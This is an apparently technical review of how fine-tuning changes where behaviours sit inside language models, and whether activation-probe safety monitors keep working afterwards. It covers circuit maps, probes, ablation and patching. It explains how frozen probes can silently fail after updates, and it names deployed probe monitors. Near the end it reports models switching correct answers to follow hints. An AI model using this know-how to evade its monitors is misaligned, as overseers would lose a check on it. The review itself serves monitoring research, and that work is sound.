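# How fine-tuning changes where a behaviour sits inside a language model, and what that does to monitors

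## Circuits, directions and probes, and what it means for a behaviour to have a location

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the numbers inside such a network produce its output, have found that a behaviour often depends on a small part of the network. For example, refusing a harmful request can depend largely on one direction in the space of thousands of dimensions in which a model represents text. A circuit map records which parts of the network a behaviour depends on. Developers can use this map to build a monitor, a program that reads those parts while the model runs and raises an alarm.

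The map describes one version of the model. Developers often keep training the model after that, to add a skill or fit it to a customer, and usually leave the monitor unchanged. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) describes an "implicit contract" that the monitor remains valid only if the representation it reads survives the update. Duan knew of no earlier work that had tested this systematically across routine updates. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an audit of alarms on AI agents, treats staleness after updates as a separate problem from whether the monitor worked well to begin with. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more generally that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

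### The parts of the network

Nearly all language models are transformers. For every token of the text, a transformer carries along a vector, a list of numbers that may be several thousand long, and passes it up through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, a small network of simple units, or neurons) works on each token's vector separately. Heads and MLP layers both read the stream and add their results to it, so the vector after layer $L$ is a plain sum:

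$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{c} o_c$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $o_c$ is the output of component $c$, where $c$ ranges over every component up to that layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

A network's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which in turn changes the activations.

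A circuit is the set of components and connections in a model that causes a given behaviour. One much-studied circuit, in OpenAI's early model GPT-2 Small, performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a group of attention heads detects the repeated name and raises the logit of the other name, "Mary".

### Directions, probes and sparse autoencoders

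A concept need not correspond to any single neuron or head. Often it shows up as a direction: the activation vector shifts a certain way when the concept is present. The simplest estimate of that direction is the difference of means. Take the average activation $z$ over prompts with the concept and subtract the average over prompts without it:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[z \mid \text{concept}] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid \text{no concept}]$$

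A linear probe classifies the same activations. It multiplies each number in the activation vector $z$ by a weight, adds up the results and a bias $b$, and converts the total into a probability, $\sigma(w \cdot z + b)$. The weights $w$ and the bias are learned from labelled examples. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes a probe of this kind on a single layer as the baseline for activation monitoring. The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

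*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that difference of means and a probe can give different directions from the same data. Difference of means estimates how activations change with the concept, whereas a probe finds the weights that best detect it. Suppose an activation has two numbers, $z = (2c + n,\ n)$, where $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is random noise added to both. The difference of means is $(2, 0)$, but the best probe has weights $(1, -1)$, because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the noise.

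If fine-tuning rotates the concept's direction by 45 degrees to $(2, 2)$, the probe's total is always zero and the probe is useless. If it rotates the direction by 45 degrees the other way, to $(2, -2)$, the total is 4 whenever the concept is present, and the probe separates the concept's presence from its absence more widely than before. Knowing the angle of rotation is therefore not enough to tell whether an old probe still works, and someone has to run the probe to find out.

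Both methods need labelled examples of the concept, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Because only a few features can be active at once, each one often matches something a person can recognise. Fel and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, trained one on an image model for chest X-rays. It had 12,288 features for activations of 768 numbers, with 64 features active at a time. The task was to diagnose a collapsed lung, but every patient with the condition in the training images also had a chest drain to treat it, so a classifier could score well by detecting the drain. They kept the 120 features that best separated patients with the condition from those without it, and had a language model describe what each one marked, without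 giving it any labels for drains. It described feature 216 as the slanting line of a drain across the lung.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning is further training of a model already trained on a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with good answers, and each update makes the tokens of those answers more probable. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. A common algorithm for this, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward rule or a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular variant, compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same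 prompt.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the form of the update and can be used with any of these objectives. It freezes a weight matrix $W$, trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and adds their product to $W$, giving $W' = W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the rank Duan used, the adapter has about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Operators can run the adapter alongside the model or merge it into the weights. QLoRA first compresses the base model to about four bits per weight, then trains the adapter on it.

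A small adapter can still have a large effect on a monitor. A rank-one update, $-vv^{\top}W$, is enough to stop a matrix $W$ from writing along a unit direction $v$. A rank-16 adapter therefore has more than enough rank to move a direction that a probe depends on.

None of these objectives includes a term for where in the network a behaviour should sit. If two internal arrangements reduce the training loss equally well, nothing in the objective favours the one on the existing map. Fel and colleagues make this argument in more general terms.

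### Finding a location by intervention

Researchers show that a component carries a behaviour by interfering with the component. One method, ablation, removes the component's contribution by replacing its output with zeros, its average output over many prompts, or its output on an unrelated prompt. For a direction $v$ of unit length, ablation subtracts the part of the activation $z$ that lies along $v$, leaving $z - (z \cdot v)v$. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests before ablation and 20% after, its refusals depended on the ablated part.

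Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run the model on a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which differs only in the respect of interest and does not elicit it. They then copy an activation from one run into the other. Heimersheim and Nanda, in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), distinguish two uses of the method. Copying from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If two attention heads do the same job, for example, either may be sufficient to restore the behaviour even though neither is necessary.

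A common effect score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

If the logit of "Mary" leads by 4 in the clean run, by 0 in the corrupted run and by 3 after patching, the effect is 0.75. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes an effect near 1 to mean that the component is a sufficient causal mediator for the information under study. Researchers can also patch a single direction in the activation and leave the rest unchanged, which the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes as a more targeted intervention.

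The resulting map depends on how the researchers made it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied the evaluation metric and the way of corrupting the prompt, and found that these choices could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), patching in zeros or random noise can also push the network into a state that it never reaches on real text.

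*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) quantifies this worry with a scale, which matters for comparisons before and after training. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. The scale assigns a dose $\lambda$ of +1 to the neuron's normal value on the true statement, 0 to the midpoint of 2, where no information about truth remains, and −1 to the value for the false statement. Setting the neuron to zero then gives $\lambda = -2$, which inverts the signal and doubles it. Now suppose fine-tuning shifts the two values to 1 and −1. The neuron distinguishes true from false just as well as before, but zero is now the midpoint, so the same ablation only removes the signal. A researcher who compared the two ablations would wrongly conclude that the neuron had become less important.

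### Compensation without any training

Ablation can also understate how much a component contributes to the intact model, because other components can compensate within the same forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer causes another to increase its effect and partly make up for the loss, even though no weights change.

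Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on when this happens. They studied four instruction-tuned models that judged statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Further up the network they found directions that push against the verdict in the intact model, which they call counterweights. The contribution of such a direction $r$ follows a straight line,

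$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

with a negative slope $\gamma_r$. Say the core neuron adds 5 to the margin of the right answer, a counterweight subtracts 2 in response, and everything else adds 4, for a margin of 7. With the core's signal gone, the counterweight has nothing to oppose and drops to 0, and the margin is 4. The ablation shows a loss of 3 for a neuron that contributed 5.

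Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 downstream directions and found a reliable slope in 68, of which 52 ran against the core and 16 with it. They chose the candidates for their visible links to words about truth and falsity, so that ratio may not hold for networks in general. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach fitted the same law, and all seven were counterweights. An earlier systematic study had concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have one mechanism. The straight-line account looks like the better explanation in the two tasks where Ahmad and colleagues have tested it so far.

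Finding a backup head after fine-tuning is no evidence that fine-tuning created it, because the head may already have been there. The only way to find out is to run the same intervention on the model from before fine-tuning.

### Reading a concept is not the same as finding its use

A successful probe shows that a model's activations encode a concept, but not that the model uses it, so it doesn't prove where a behaviour is located. It is tempting to treat it as proof because a probe is easy to train, while ablation and patching are laborious. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applications. The model may represent an applicant's gender because the text reveals it, without basing its score on gender. A probe would detect gender equally well whether or not the score depended on it.

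*Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes could detect hallucinations from a model's activations before it had written anything, but steering the activations using those probes did not correct the answers in any of the seven models tested. The models may still have used the information, because a direction that is good for detecting a concept may be a poor one for changing it, as in the two-number example above. A probe can also score highly by relying on a shortcut. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* notes that even an AUC of 0.998 doesn't necessarily mean that a detector identifies malicious content.

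A monitor can work even if its probe detects something that only correlates with the behaviour, as long as the correlation lasts. Fine-tuning can break that correlation in two ways. The model may stop acting on a concept that the probe still detects, or it may keep acting on the concept but represent it in a form the old probe misses.

This matters because most monitors in use are probes, and few if any are full circuit maps. Developers favour probes because they add little computation, since the model already computes the activations they read. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) matched medium-sized language models acting as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has deployed probes against cyber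 misuse in Gemini. In its experiments, a probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of requests to a language model, and the pair made fewer errors than either alone. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe as the first stage of a production-grade safeguard. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a model-based reviewer.

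A probe on layer 20 depends only on the residual stream at layer 20. Different heads could replace every head in the circuit beneath it, and the probe would work as before if they wrote the same vector. The probe might fail, though, if the original heads kept the same function but wrote along a slightly different direction.

### Four things that can happen to a location

When a behaviour survives fine-tuning, training can still affect the components or directions that produce it. Training may strengthen the behaviour in place, so that the same components or directions have a larger effect. It may concentrate the behaviour in fewer of them, or distribute it across more, so that researchers must remove more of them to stop it. It may also relocate the behaviour, so that it depends on different components or directions.

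This invented example applies the definitions to four attention heads. The numbers are each head's contribution to the logit margin in favour of refusing, and the behaviour counts as stopped once 80% of the total margin is gone.

| | Head A | Head B | Head C | Head D | Total | Fewest heads to remove | Share carried by A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 (A, B) | 80% |
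| Strengthened in place | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 2 (A, B) | 80% |
| Concentrated | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 (A) | 100% |
| Distributed | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 4 (all) | 50% |
| Relocated | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 2 (C, D) | 20% |

The concentrated, distributed and relocated models look the same as the original from the outside, because each has a margin of 10. A monitor on heads A and B would cover the whole effect in one of these models but only a fifth of it in another. The same table could also describe four directions within one layer.

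In real cases, a behaviour can grow stronger and more concentrated in the same run, and the effects of separate heads rarely add up as neatly as they do here. When Ahmad and colleagues disturbed two core neurons together at low doses, the downstream response exceeded the sum of the responses to disturbing each alone. Researchers therefore have to remove components both individually and together to tell a distributed behaviour from a concentrated one.

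### Five levels of monitoring

We also need to define when a monitor "still works", because a developer can train a new probe when an old one fails. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels, each allowing more of the original monitor to change than the last. They devised the scale for models trained against a probe, but it fits any kind of fine-tuning.

| Level | Monitor on the updated model | What it suggests if every lower level has failed |
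|---|---|---|
| L1 | The original linear probe, unchanged (a frozen probe) | — |
| L2 | A new linear probe at the same layer (a refitted probe) | The concept has moved to another direction but remains linearly readable |
| L3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The layer still holds the concept, in a form that no linear probe can read |
| L4 | A new probe at a different layer | The concept is readable elsewhere in the same model |
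| L5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | The text gives the behaviour away, and the activations may not |

Each case of fine-tuning below is judged by the lowest level that still works. L1 requires no extra work. L2 requires fresh activations from the updated model, normally with labels, and someone who knows that the update took place. L5 does not use the model's internals, so success there does not show that the concept can be read from them. Fel and colleagues do not claim that the scale covers every way a concept can escape detection. For example, training might spread it across several layers or token positions.

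The levels measure whether a concept is readable, while the four outcomes describe what causes the behaviour, so one cannot be inferred from the other. A relocated circuit may leave L1 intact if the new heads write to the same direction. Strengthening a behaviour in place will often leave AUROC high but still cause false alarms in a deployed monitor. This is because larger activations can push harmless requests past the monitor's fixed alarm threshold, and AUROC does not depend on that threshold. An outright failure at L1 is harder to notice, because a frozen probe that can no longer read its concept still returns a score for every prompt, and the scores may look ordinary until someone checks them against labelled examples run through the updated model.

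## Circuits for simple tasks, followed through ordinary fine-tuning

Most fine-tuning aims only to improve a skill, such as arithmetic. Its effect on an existing circuit is the baseline for cases where someone deliberately trains against a part of the model they have located. Researchers have measured this effect mostly on small tasks with one-word answers, because they can find the circuits for those tasks with some confidence.

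Papers from 2024 and 2025 found that the circuit persists and grows stronger, while a paper from May 2026 concluded that circuits migrate so much that a map made before training cannot guide the training. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from how each paper measures change.

### The same heads with a larger effect

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies entity tracking, the ability to keep track of which object is where. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q...") and ends with "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects gives an accuracy of 0.14. The paper compares Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it for other purposes. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy on the box task from 0.66 to 0.82.

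Path patching, which replaces the signal along one connection at a time, revealed the circuit in Llama-7B: 72 attention heads in four groups. Structure readers collect information about each box's clause, and position detectors use it to compute the right object's position in the list. Position transmitters carry that position to the end of the prompt, where value fetchers use it to find the object and copy its name.

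Prakash and colleagues then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the output of every other head with its average.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
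| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets with the same number of heads as the circuit scored about zero. After arithmetic training, the original circuit alone performed better than the full Llama-7B had before training, so training strengthened the behaviour where it already was.

The remaining nine or ten points needed other heads. Prakash and colleagues searched again in Goat-7B and found a circuit of 175 heads, which they describe as roughly a superset of the old one. By their own counts, 54 of the 72 original entries (three quarters) reappear in the same group. The growth from 72 to 175 is also hard to interpret, partly because path patching ranks heads but gives no cut-off, and the researchers kept 90 heads for Llama-7B and 200 for Goat-7B before pruning. Also, when they ran the 175-head circuit alone in the original Llama-7B, it scored 0.77, so many of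 the extra heads could probably help with the task before any fine-tuning.

Removing heads gives better evidence that the behaviour became more distributed. Llama-7B's score falls to 0.19, close to guessing, without its 40 value fetcher heads, while Goat-7B still scores 0.41 without its 68 value fetcher heads. Backup heads may explain part of both scores.

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary activation patching copies activations between two prompts in one model, while this method copies them between two models on the same prompt. They ran Goat-7B on a prompt and saved the outputs of one group of heads, then ran Llama-7B on the same prompt with those outputs in place of its own. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Copying the position transmitters' outputs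 also helped substantially.

The later layers of Llama-7B could use the heads' new outputs, which would not have been possible if fine-tuning had changed the directions along which the heads write. That is encouraging for probes, which also read what the heads write. But the value fetchers come last in the circuit, so their saved outputs include the effects of all the earlier heads in Goat-7B. The improvement passes through the value fetchers, but training may have made its changes earlier in the model.

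In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 Small directly on indirect object identification, the task the circuit performs. They used 6,360 examples and between 1 and 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The logit of the correct name initially exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.55. This gap grew to 11.56 after 3 epochs and 26.83 after 100.

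Chhabra and colleagues searched for the circuit again at each stage and compared it with the original circuit run inside the fine-tuned model. The newly added heads accounted for 2.2 of the new circuit's lead of 11.5 after 3 epochs, and for only 0.41 of 26.65 after 100. The original circuit therefore accounted for about 81% of the lead after 3 epochs and 98% after 100. The researchers call this amplification, and it is an even clearer example of a circuit strengthening in place than entity tracking.

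Head 10 in layer 10 (L10H10) began as a backup name mover, which copies the right name mainly when the regular name movers aren't working. After 3 epochs of fine-tuning, it behaved like a regular name mover, and its direct contribution to the lead had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. A map of the circuit made before fine-tuning would still list the correct heads, but its description of L10H10's role would be out of date.

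The negative name movers, which make the right name less likely, also grew stronger, even though the training rewarded that name. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues describe would behave this way, because they oppose a signal more strongly as it grows.

Chhabra and colleagues also trained the model on wrong answers, using text that ended with the repeated name ("Mark gave flowers to Mark"). In five epochs, the correct name's lead over the repeated one fell from 3.55 to −11.06. Most of the change took place inside the original circuit. L9H9, a name mover that had promoted the correct name, now suppressed it and promoted the repeated one, and the negative name movers reversed as well. A monitor that used L9H9's output to identify the recipient would get the wrong person, even though L9H9 was still part of the circuit. Retraining on correct examples restored the original mechanism.

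### Connections change more than components

GPT-2 Small already got about 98% of these name questions right before fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, objected that fine-tuning is least disruptive on such tasks, so they chose arithmetic that the model did badly. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for example, Pythia-1.4B's score rose from 18.3% to 79.2% with full fine-tuning.

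They extracted a circuit before training and at ten checkpoints during it. Their method estimates the effect of each connection from gradients (the slopes that training itself uses) instead of patching connections one by one, and they kept the top 5% of connections each time. To measure turnover, they counted how many components, or connections, entered or left the circuit at each of the $n$ steps between checkpoints. If $d_k$ is the count at step $k$ and the initial circuit had $N$ of them, the average turnover per step is

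$$\text{turnover} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n}{n N}$$ The rate for connections was two to three times the rate for components. Connections changed mostly in the middle layers, new components appeared in the middle and later layers, and the early layers hardly changed. Connections also changed more than components under full fine-tuning, with two other kinds of adapter, and in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B.

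Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning builds a new circuit, mainly by rewiring. Part of the difference in stability between components and connections comes from how they count changes. A component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its connections does, so components are bound to look more stable. Because of the 5% quota, each connection that enters the circuit pushes another out, even if the other's effect has not changed. A connection near the cut-off can be counted as a change several times if it repeatedly enters and leaves.

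The model got only 18% of sums right before fine-tuning and most of them right afterwards, so the circuits found before and after produce largely different answers. Much of the behaviour was therefore new, which means this is not a clear case of an existing behaviour moving to a different part of the model.

Even so, the result shows a weakness in circuit maps that only list heads. If a head stays in the circuit but takes its input from different components, its output may come to represent something else, and the list would not show the change.

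### Using an old map to guide new training

Some developers use circuit maps to find the components that matter for a task, then train only those and freeze the rest to protect the model's other abilities. If the circuit moves during training, this method freezes components that the task will come to depend on.

*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. Each run used supervised fine-tuning on one of five target tasks: arithmetic, Boolean logic, film-review sentiment, resolving ambiguous references, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. It also trained the model to maintain its performance on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. Each run lasted 10 epochs, with 20 measurements per epoch. In this study, a component is a single weight matrix, such as the query matrix of one attention head, which helps set where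 the head attends.

They introduced three measures. Circuit distance and circuit stability each follow a single circuit, while circuit conflict counts clashes between the circuits of different tasks. Write $I(i \to j)$ for the effect of a connection, meaning how much the model's output changes when researchers patch the signal from component $i$ to component $j$. Circuit distance adds up how much these effects differ between the old weights $\theta$ and the new weights $\theta'$:

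$$CD = \sum_{(i,j)} \left| I(i \to j)^{\theta} - I(i \to j)^{\theta'} \right|$$

Chen and colleagues then normalise the total by the largest range of effects observed, so that they can compare tasks.

Circuit stability is measured within a single version of the model. Researchers draw two random samples, each a fifth of the task's examples, find a circuit from each, and rank all connections by effect. Stability is the average rank correlation between the two rankings. A value near 1 means that the model uses the same connections in nearly the same order of importance whichever examples are sampled.

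Circuit distance rose during training on every task, and attention matrices generally moved more than MLP matrices. For induction, the skill of continuing a pattern seen earlier in the prompt, the distances in Mistral-7B were 1.65 for attention and 0.84 for MLPs, in units of $10^{-5}$. For the factual dataset FEVER, they were 1.15 and 0.46. Chen and colleagues infer that skills, which rely on attention, move easily, while factual knowledge in the MLPs mostly stays where it is.

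The comparison between the two tasks is easier to trust than the comparison between attention and MLPs. The published formula is a sum that isn't divided by the number of connections, so a larger group could score higher because of its size. By the paper's count, Mistral-7B has 64 MLP matrices out of roughly 4,000 components.

To test whether a circuit moves even when the model already performs well, they selected 500 examples for three tasks that Mistral-7B already answered correctly, and fine-tuned it on those. Attention still moved by 0.80 to 1.06, compared with 1.35 to 1.89 on tasks where the model's accuracy had started below 40%. On the "he" or "she" task, the MLPs moved slightly more than attention (0.89 against 0.80), although attention generally moved more. Accuracy on the selected examples fell by 3 to 7 points, so some of the movement probably reflects worse performance.

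The test of mapped training compared three runs: training every component, training only the 800 components in the initial circuit, and training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. Both restricted runs did better than full training, but the mapped components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. On arithmetic, accuracy stayed between 0.71 and 0.76 with mapped components and between 0.72 and 0.75 with random ones, for every set size from 500 to 4,000. Chen and colleagues report that mapped components did better at set sizes of 3,000 to 3,500, but a set that large makes up nearly 80% of the model.

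A tie between mapped and random components doesn't prove that the circuit moved. If training can succeed with any 800 matrices, the two runs will tie even when the circuit stays where it was. Chen and colleagues suggest that having fewer weights to adjust may simply have made training easier.

Their follow-up is stronger evidence. They ran an unrestricted fine-tuning on arithmetic, found the circuit in the fine-tuned model, and used it to choose which components to train in a new run. This worked considerably better than choosing them from the initial circuit. The results would have been the same if the two circuits had contained the same components.

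This also explains an apparently opposite result from Wang and colleagues. They gave larger LoRA adapters to five layers chosen by circuit analysis, and compared this with giving them to five random layers. On addition and subtraction up to 300, accuracy was 82.7% with the chosen layers and 77.5% with the random ones. On continuing number sequences, it was 92.2% and 81.7%. But they chose the layers by comparing circuits from before and after an earlier fine-tuning run, so they already knew where the changes would occur. In both papers, the circuit information that helped came from a model that had finished training.

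Earlier work on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge or skills from a model, had reported that localization helped a lot. To explain this, Chen and colleagues compared unlearning WMDP-Bio, a set of questions on hazardous biology, with unlearning induction. In the table, forgetting is 1 minus accuracy on the material to be removed, and retention is accuracy on OpenBookQA.

| Target | Components trained | Forgetting | Retention | Attention distance | MLP distance |
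|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| WMDP-Bio | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| WMDP-Bio | Mapped | 0.736 | 0.457 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Induction | Mapped | 0.955 | 0.367 | 1.56 | 1.11 |

On WMDP-Bio, the map beat the random choice by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on retention. On induction, the gains were 0.3 and 0.8 points. Chen and colleagues argue that localization looked good in earlier work because researchers had tested it mainly on factual knowledge, whose circuits move less. These results give that argument some support, but the gaps are small and come from one dataset of each kind. Low accuracy also does not show that the knowledge is gone, so a relearning test is needed to check.

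### Why circuit distance can rise without relocation

Circuit distance measures any change in the effects, including growth. Suppose three connections have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before training. In one model, training makes every effect half as large again. In another, it moves part of the work from the first connection to the third. These are the distances before normalisation:

| | Connection 1 | Connection 2 | Connection 3 | Total effect | Circuit distance | Share carried by 1 and 2 |
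|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.0 | — | 90% |
| Strengthened in place | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 90% |
| Partly relocated | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 65% |

Both models have a distance of 0.5, but the behaviour has moved only in the second. Normalising by the range of effects doesn't solve the problem, because dividing 0.5 by a positive number never gives zero.

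Circuit stability does not separate them either, because it compares two samples of prompts on the same weights. A circuit that has grown evenly and works the same way on every sample will have high distance and high stability. Chen and colleagues interpret this combination as a mechanism that has moved to new components.

The same model can therefore support both the claim that a circuit persists and the claim that it migrates. GPT-2 Small's lead on the name task grew more than sevenfold, almost entirely through its original circuit, yet its circuit distance would very likely be large. For Mistral-7B, the follow-up with the later map suggests that the arithmetic circuit did partly relocate, but it is unknown how much of the measured distance this accounts for.

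### Measurements that separate growth from movement

One remedy is to compare shares instead of raw effects. Divide each effect by the total for its model, so that $p_i = I_i / \sum_k I_k$, and take half the summed differences:

$$\text{share moved} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - p'_i|$$

In the example, this measure is 0 for the strengthened circuit and 0.25 for the relocated one, because a quarter of the relocated circuit's total effect now runs through a different connection. The measure is easy to compute from the effects that circuit distance already uses, but it assumes that separate effects add up, and they often don't.

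A direct intervention avoids that assumption. Researchers can keep only the original circuit in the fine-tuned model and measure how much of the behaviour survives, as Prakash and colleagues did. They should also remove that circuit from the fine-tuned model. If the behaviour stops, it still depends on the original circuit. If it continues, other components can now produce it, and removing the circuit from the original model will show whether they already could. Running both tests on Mistral-7B with its initial arithmetic circuit would settle most of the dispute.

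Any comparison of circuits before and after fine-tuning also needs a baseline for how much the results vary when the model stays the same, because two searches can find different circuits in one model. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied two standard search methods to six tasks in five models. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A researcher who used one method before fine-tuning and the other after could therefore find a large shift even if the model had not changed.

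Li and Subramani's results also weaken some evidence for persistence. With one method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing other tasks' circuits, because the circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers. If such a circuit survives fine-tuning, this may show only that components the model uses for many tasks survived. Prakash and colleagues compared their circuit with random heads, which is a good control, but the circuit of an unrelated task would be a stricter one.

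Chance overlap also matters, and it depends on the size of the circuit. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. The initial circuit contained 297 heads, about 52% of the model's heads. The circuit after supervised fine-tuning had 265 heads and kept 52% of the original circuit's heads, while the circuit after reinforcement learning had 296 and kept 68%. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves circuits better.

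But a random set of 265 heads would include 46% of the original circuit on average, and a random set of 296 would include 51%. The supervised model is only 6 points above chance, and the reinforcement learning model is 17 points above. The reported ordering holds up, but "52% preserved" suggests much more preservation than there was. Reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so some original heads must have re-entered the circuit. Training may have restored them, as Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest, or the search for circuit heads may be noisy.

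The baseline is very different for single neurons, because two random sets of 200 would share almost none. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compares the 200 most important neurons for a task in base models and in their instruction-tuned versions. Between 8% and 29% were the same, and the neurons stayed concentrated in the same late layers. The paper concludes that fine-tuning largely replaces the circuit, but even 8% is well above chance. Neuron circuits also vary a great deal between examples of the same task, without any training. Li and Subramani found that, for a typical task, only about 4% of the neurons important for one example were also important for at least half of the others. A monitor on individual neurons would therefore be fragile even without fine-tuning. A map of layers could look stable simply because it is coarse.

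A behaviour can move to different components during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows subject-verb agreement through the pretraining of Pythia-1B. The model learned agreement early, and at first head L15H7 carried most of the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. Later L13H7 took over this role, and neurons that had worked with the first head came to work with the second. The behaviour also became more concentrated as it moved, with fewer neurons representing the subject. Pretraining changes weights far more than most fine-tuning does, so this result shows that relocation is possible but is weak evidence of how often a routine update would cause it.

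A model's circuit can also change while its outputs remain correct. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trained adapters to reproduce a model's original outputs through fewer and fewer connections. In 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, the resulting circuit was smaller than the best one an established search could find with the weights fixed, by a factor of about 8 on average. The same pruning procedure without weight updates gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32. Someone checking only the model's answers would have seen little difference, although this training, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, was designed to shrink the circuit.

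The most informative experiments swap parts between checkpoints. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one ("I think the answer is B"). In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, resetting eight attention heads to their outputs on a prompt without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the hint had changed. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

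Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints. In chat format, it began to follow hints at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting the eight heads identified in Meta's instruction-tuned version reversed 54% to 73% of its switches to the hinted answer. Part of the rise came from the model learning to answer in chat format at all, since most base models rarely gave correct answers in that format. But many base models already followed hints in plain text, so the tendency existed before the fine-tuning.

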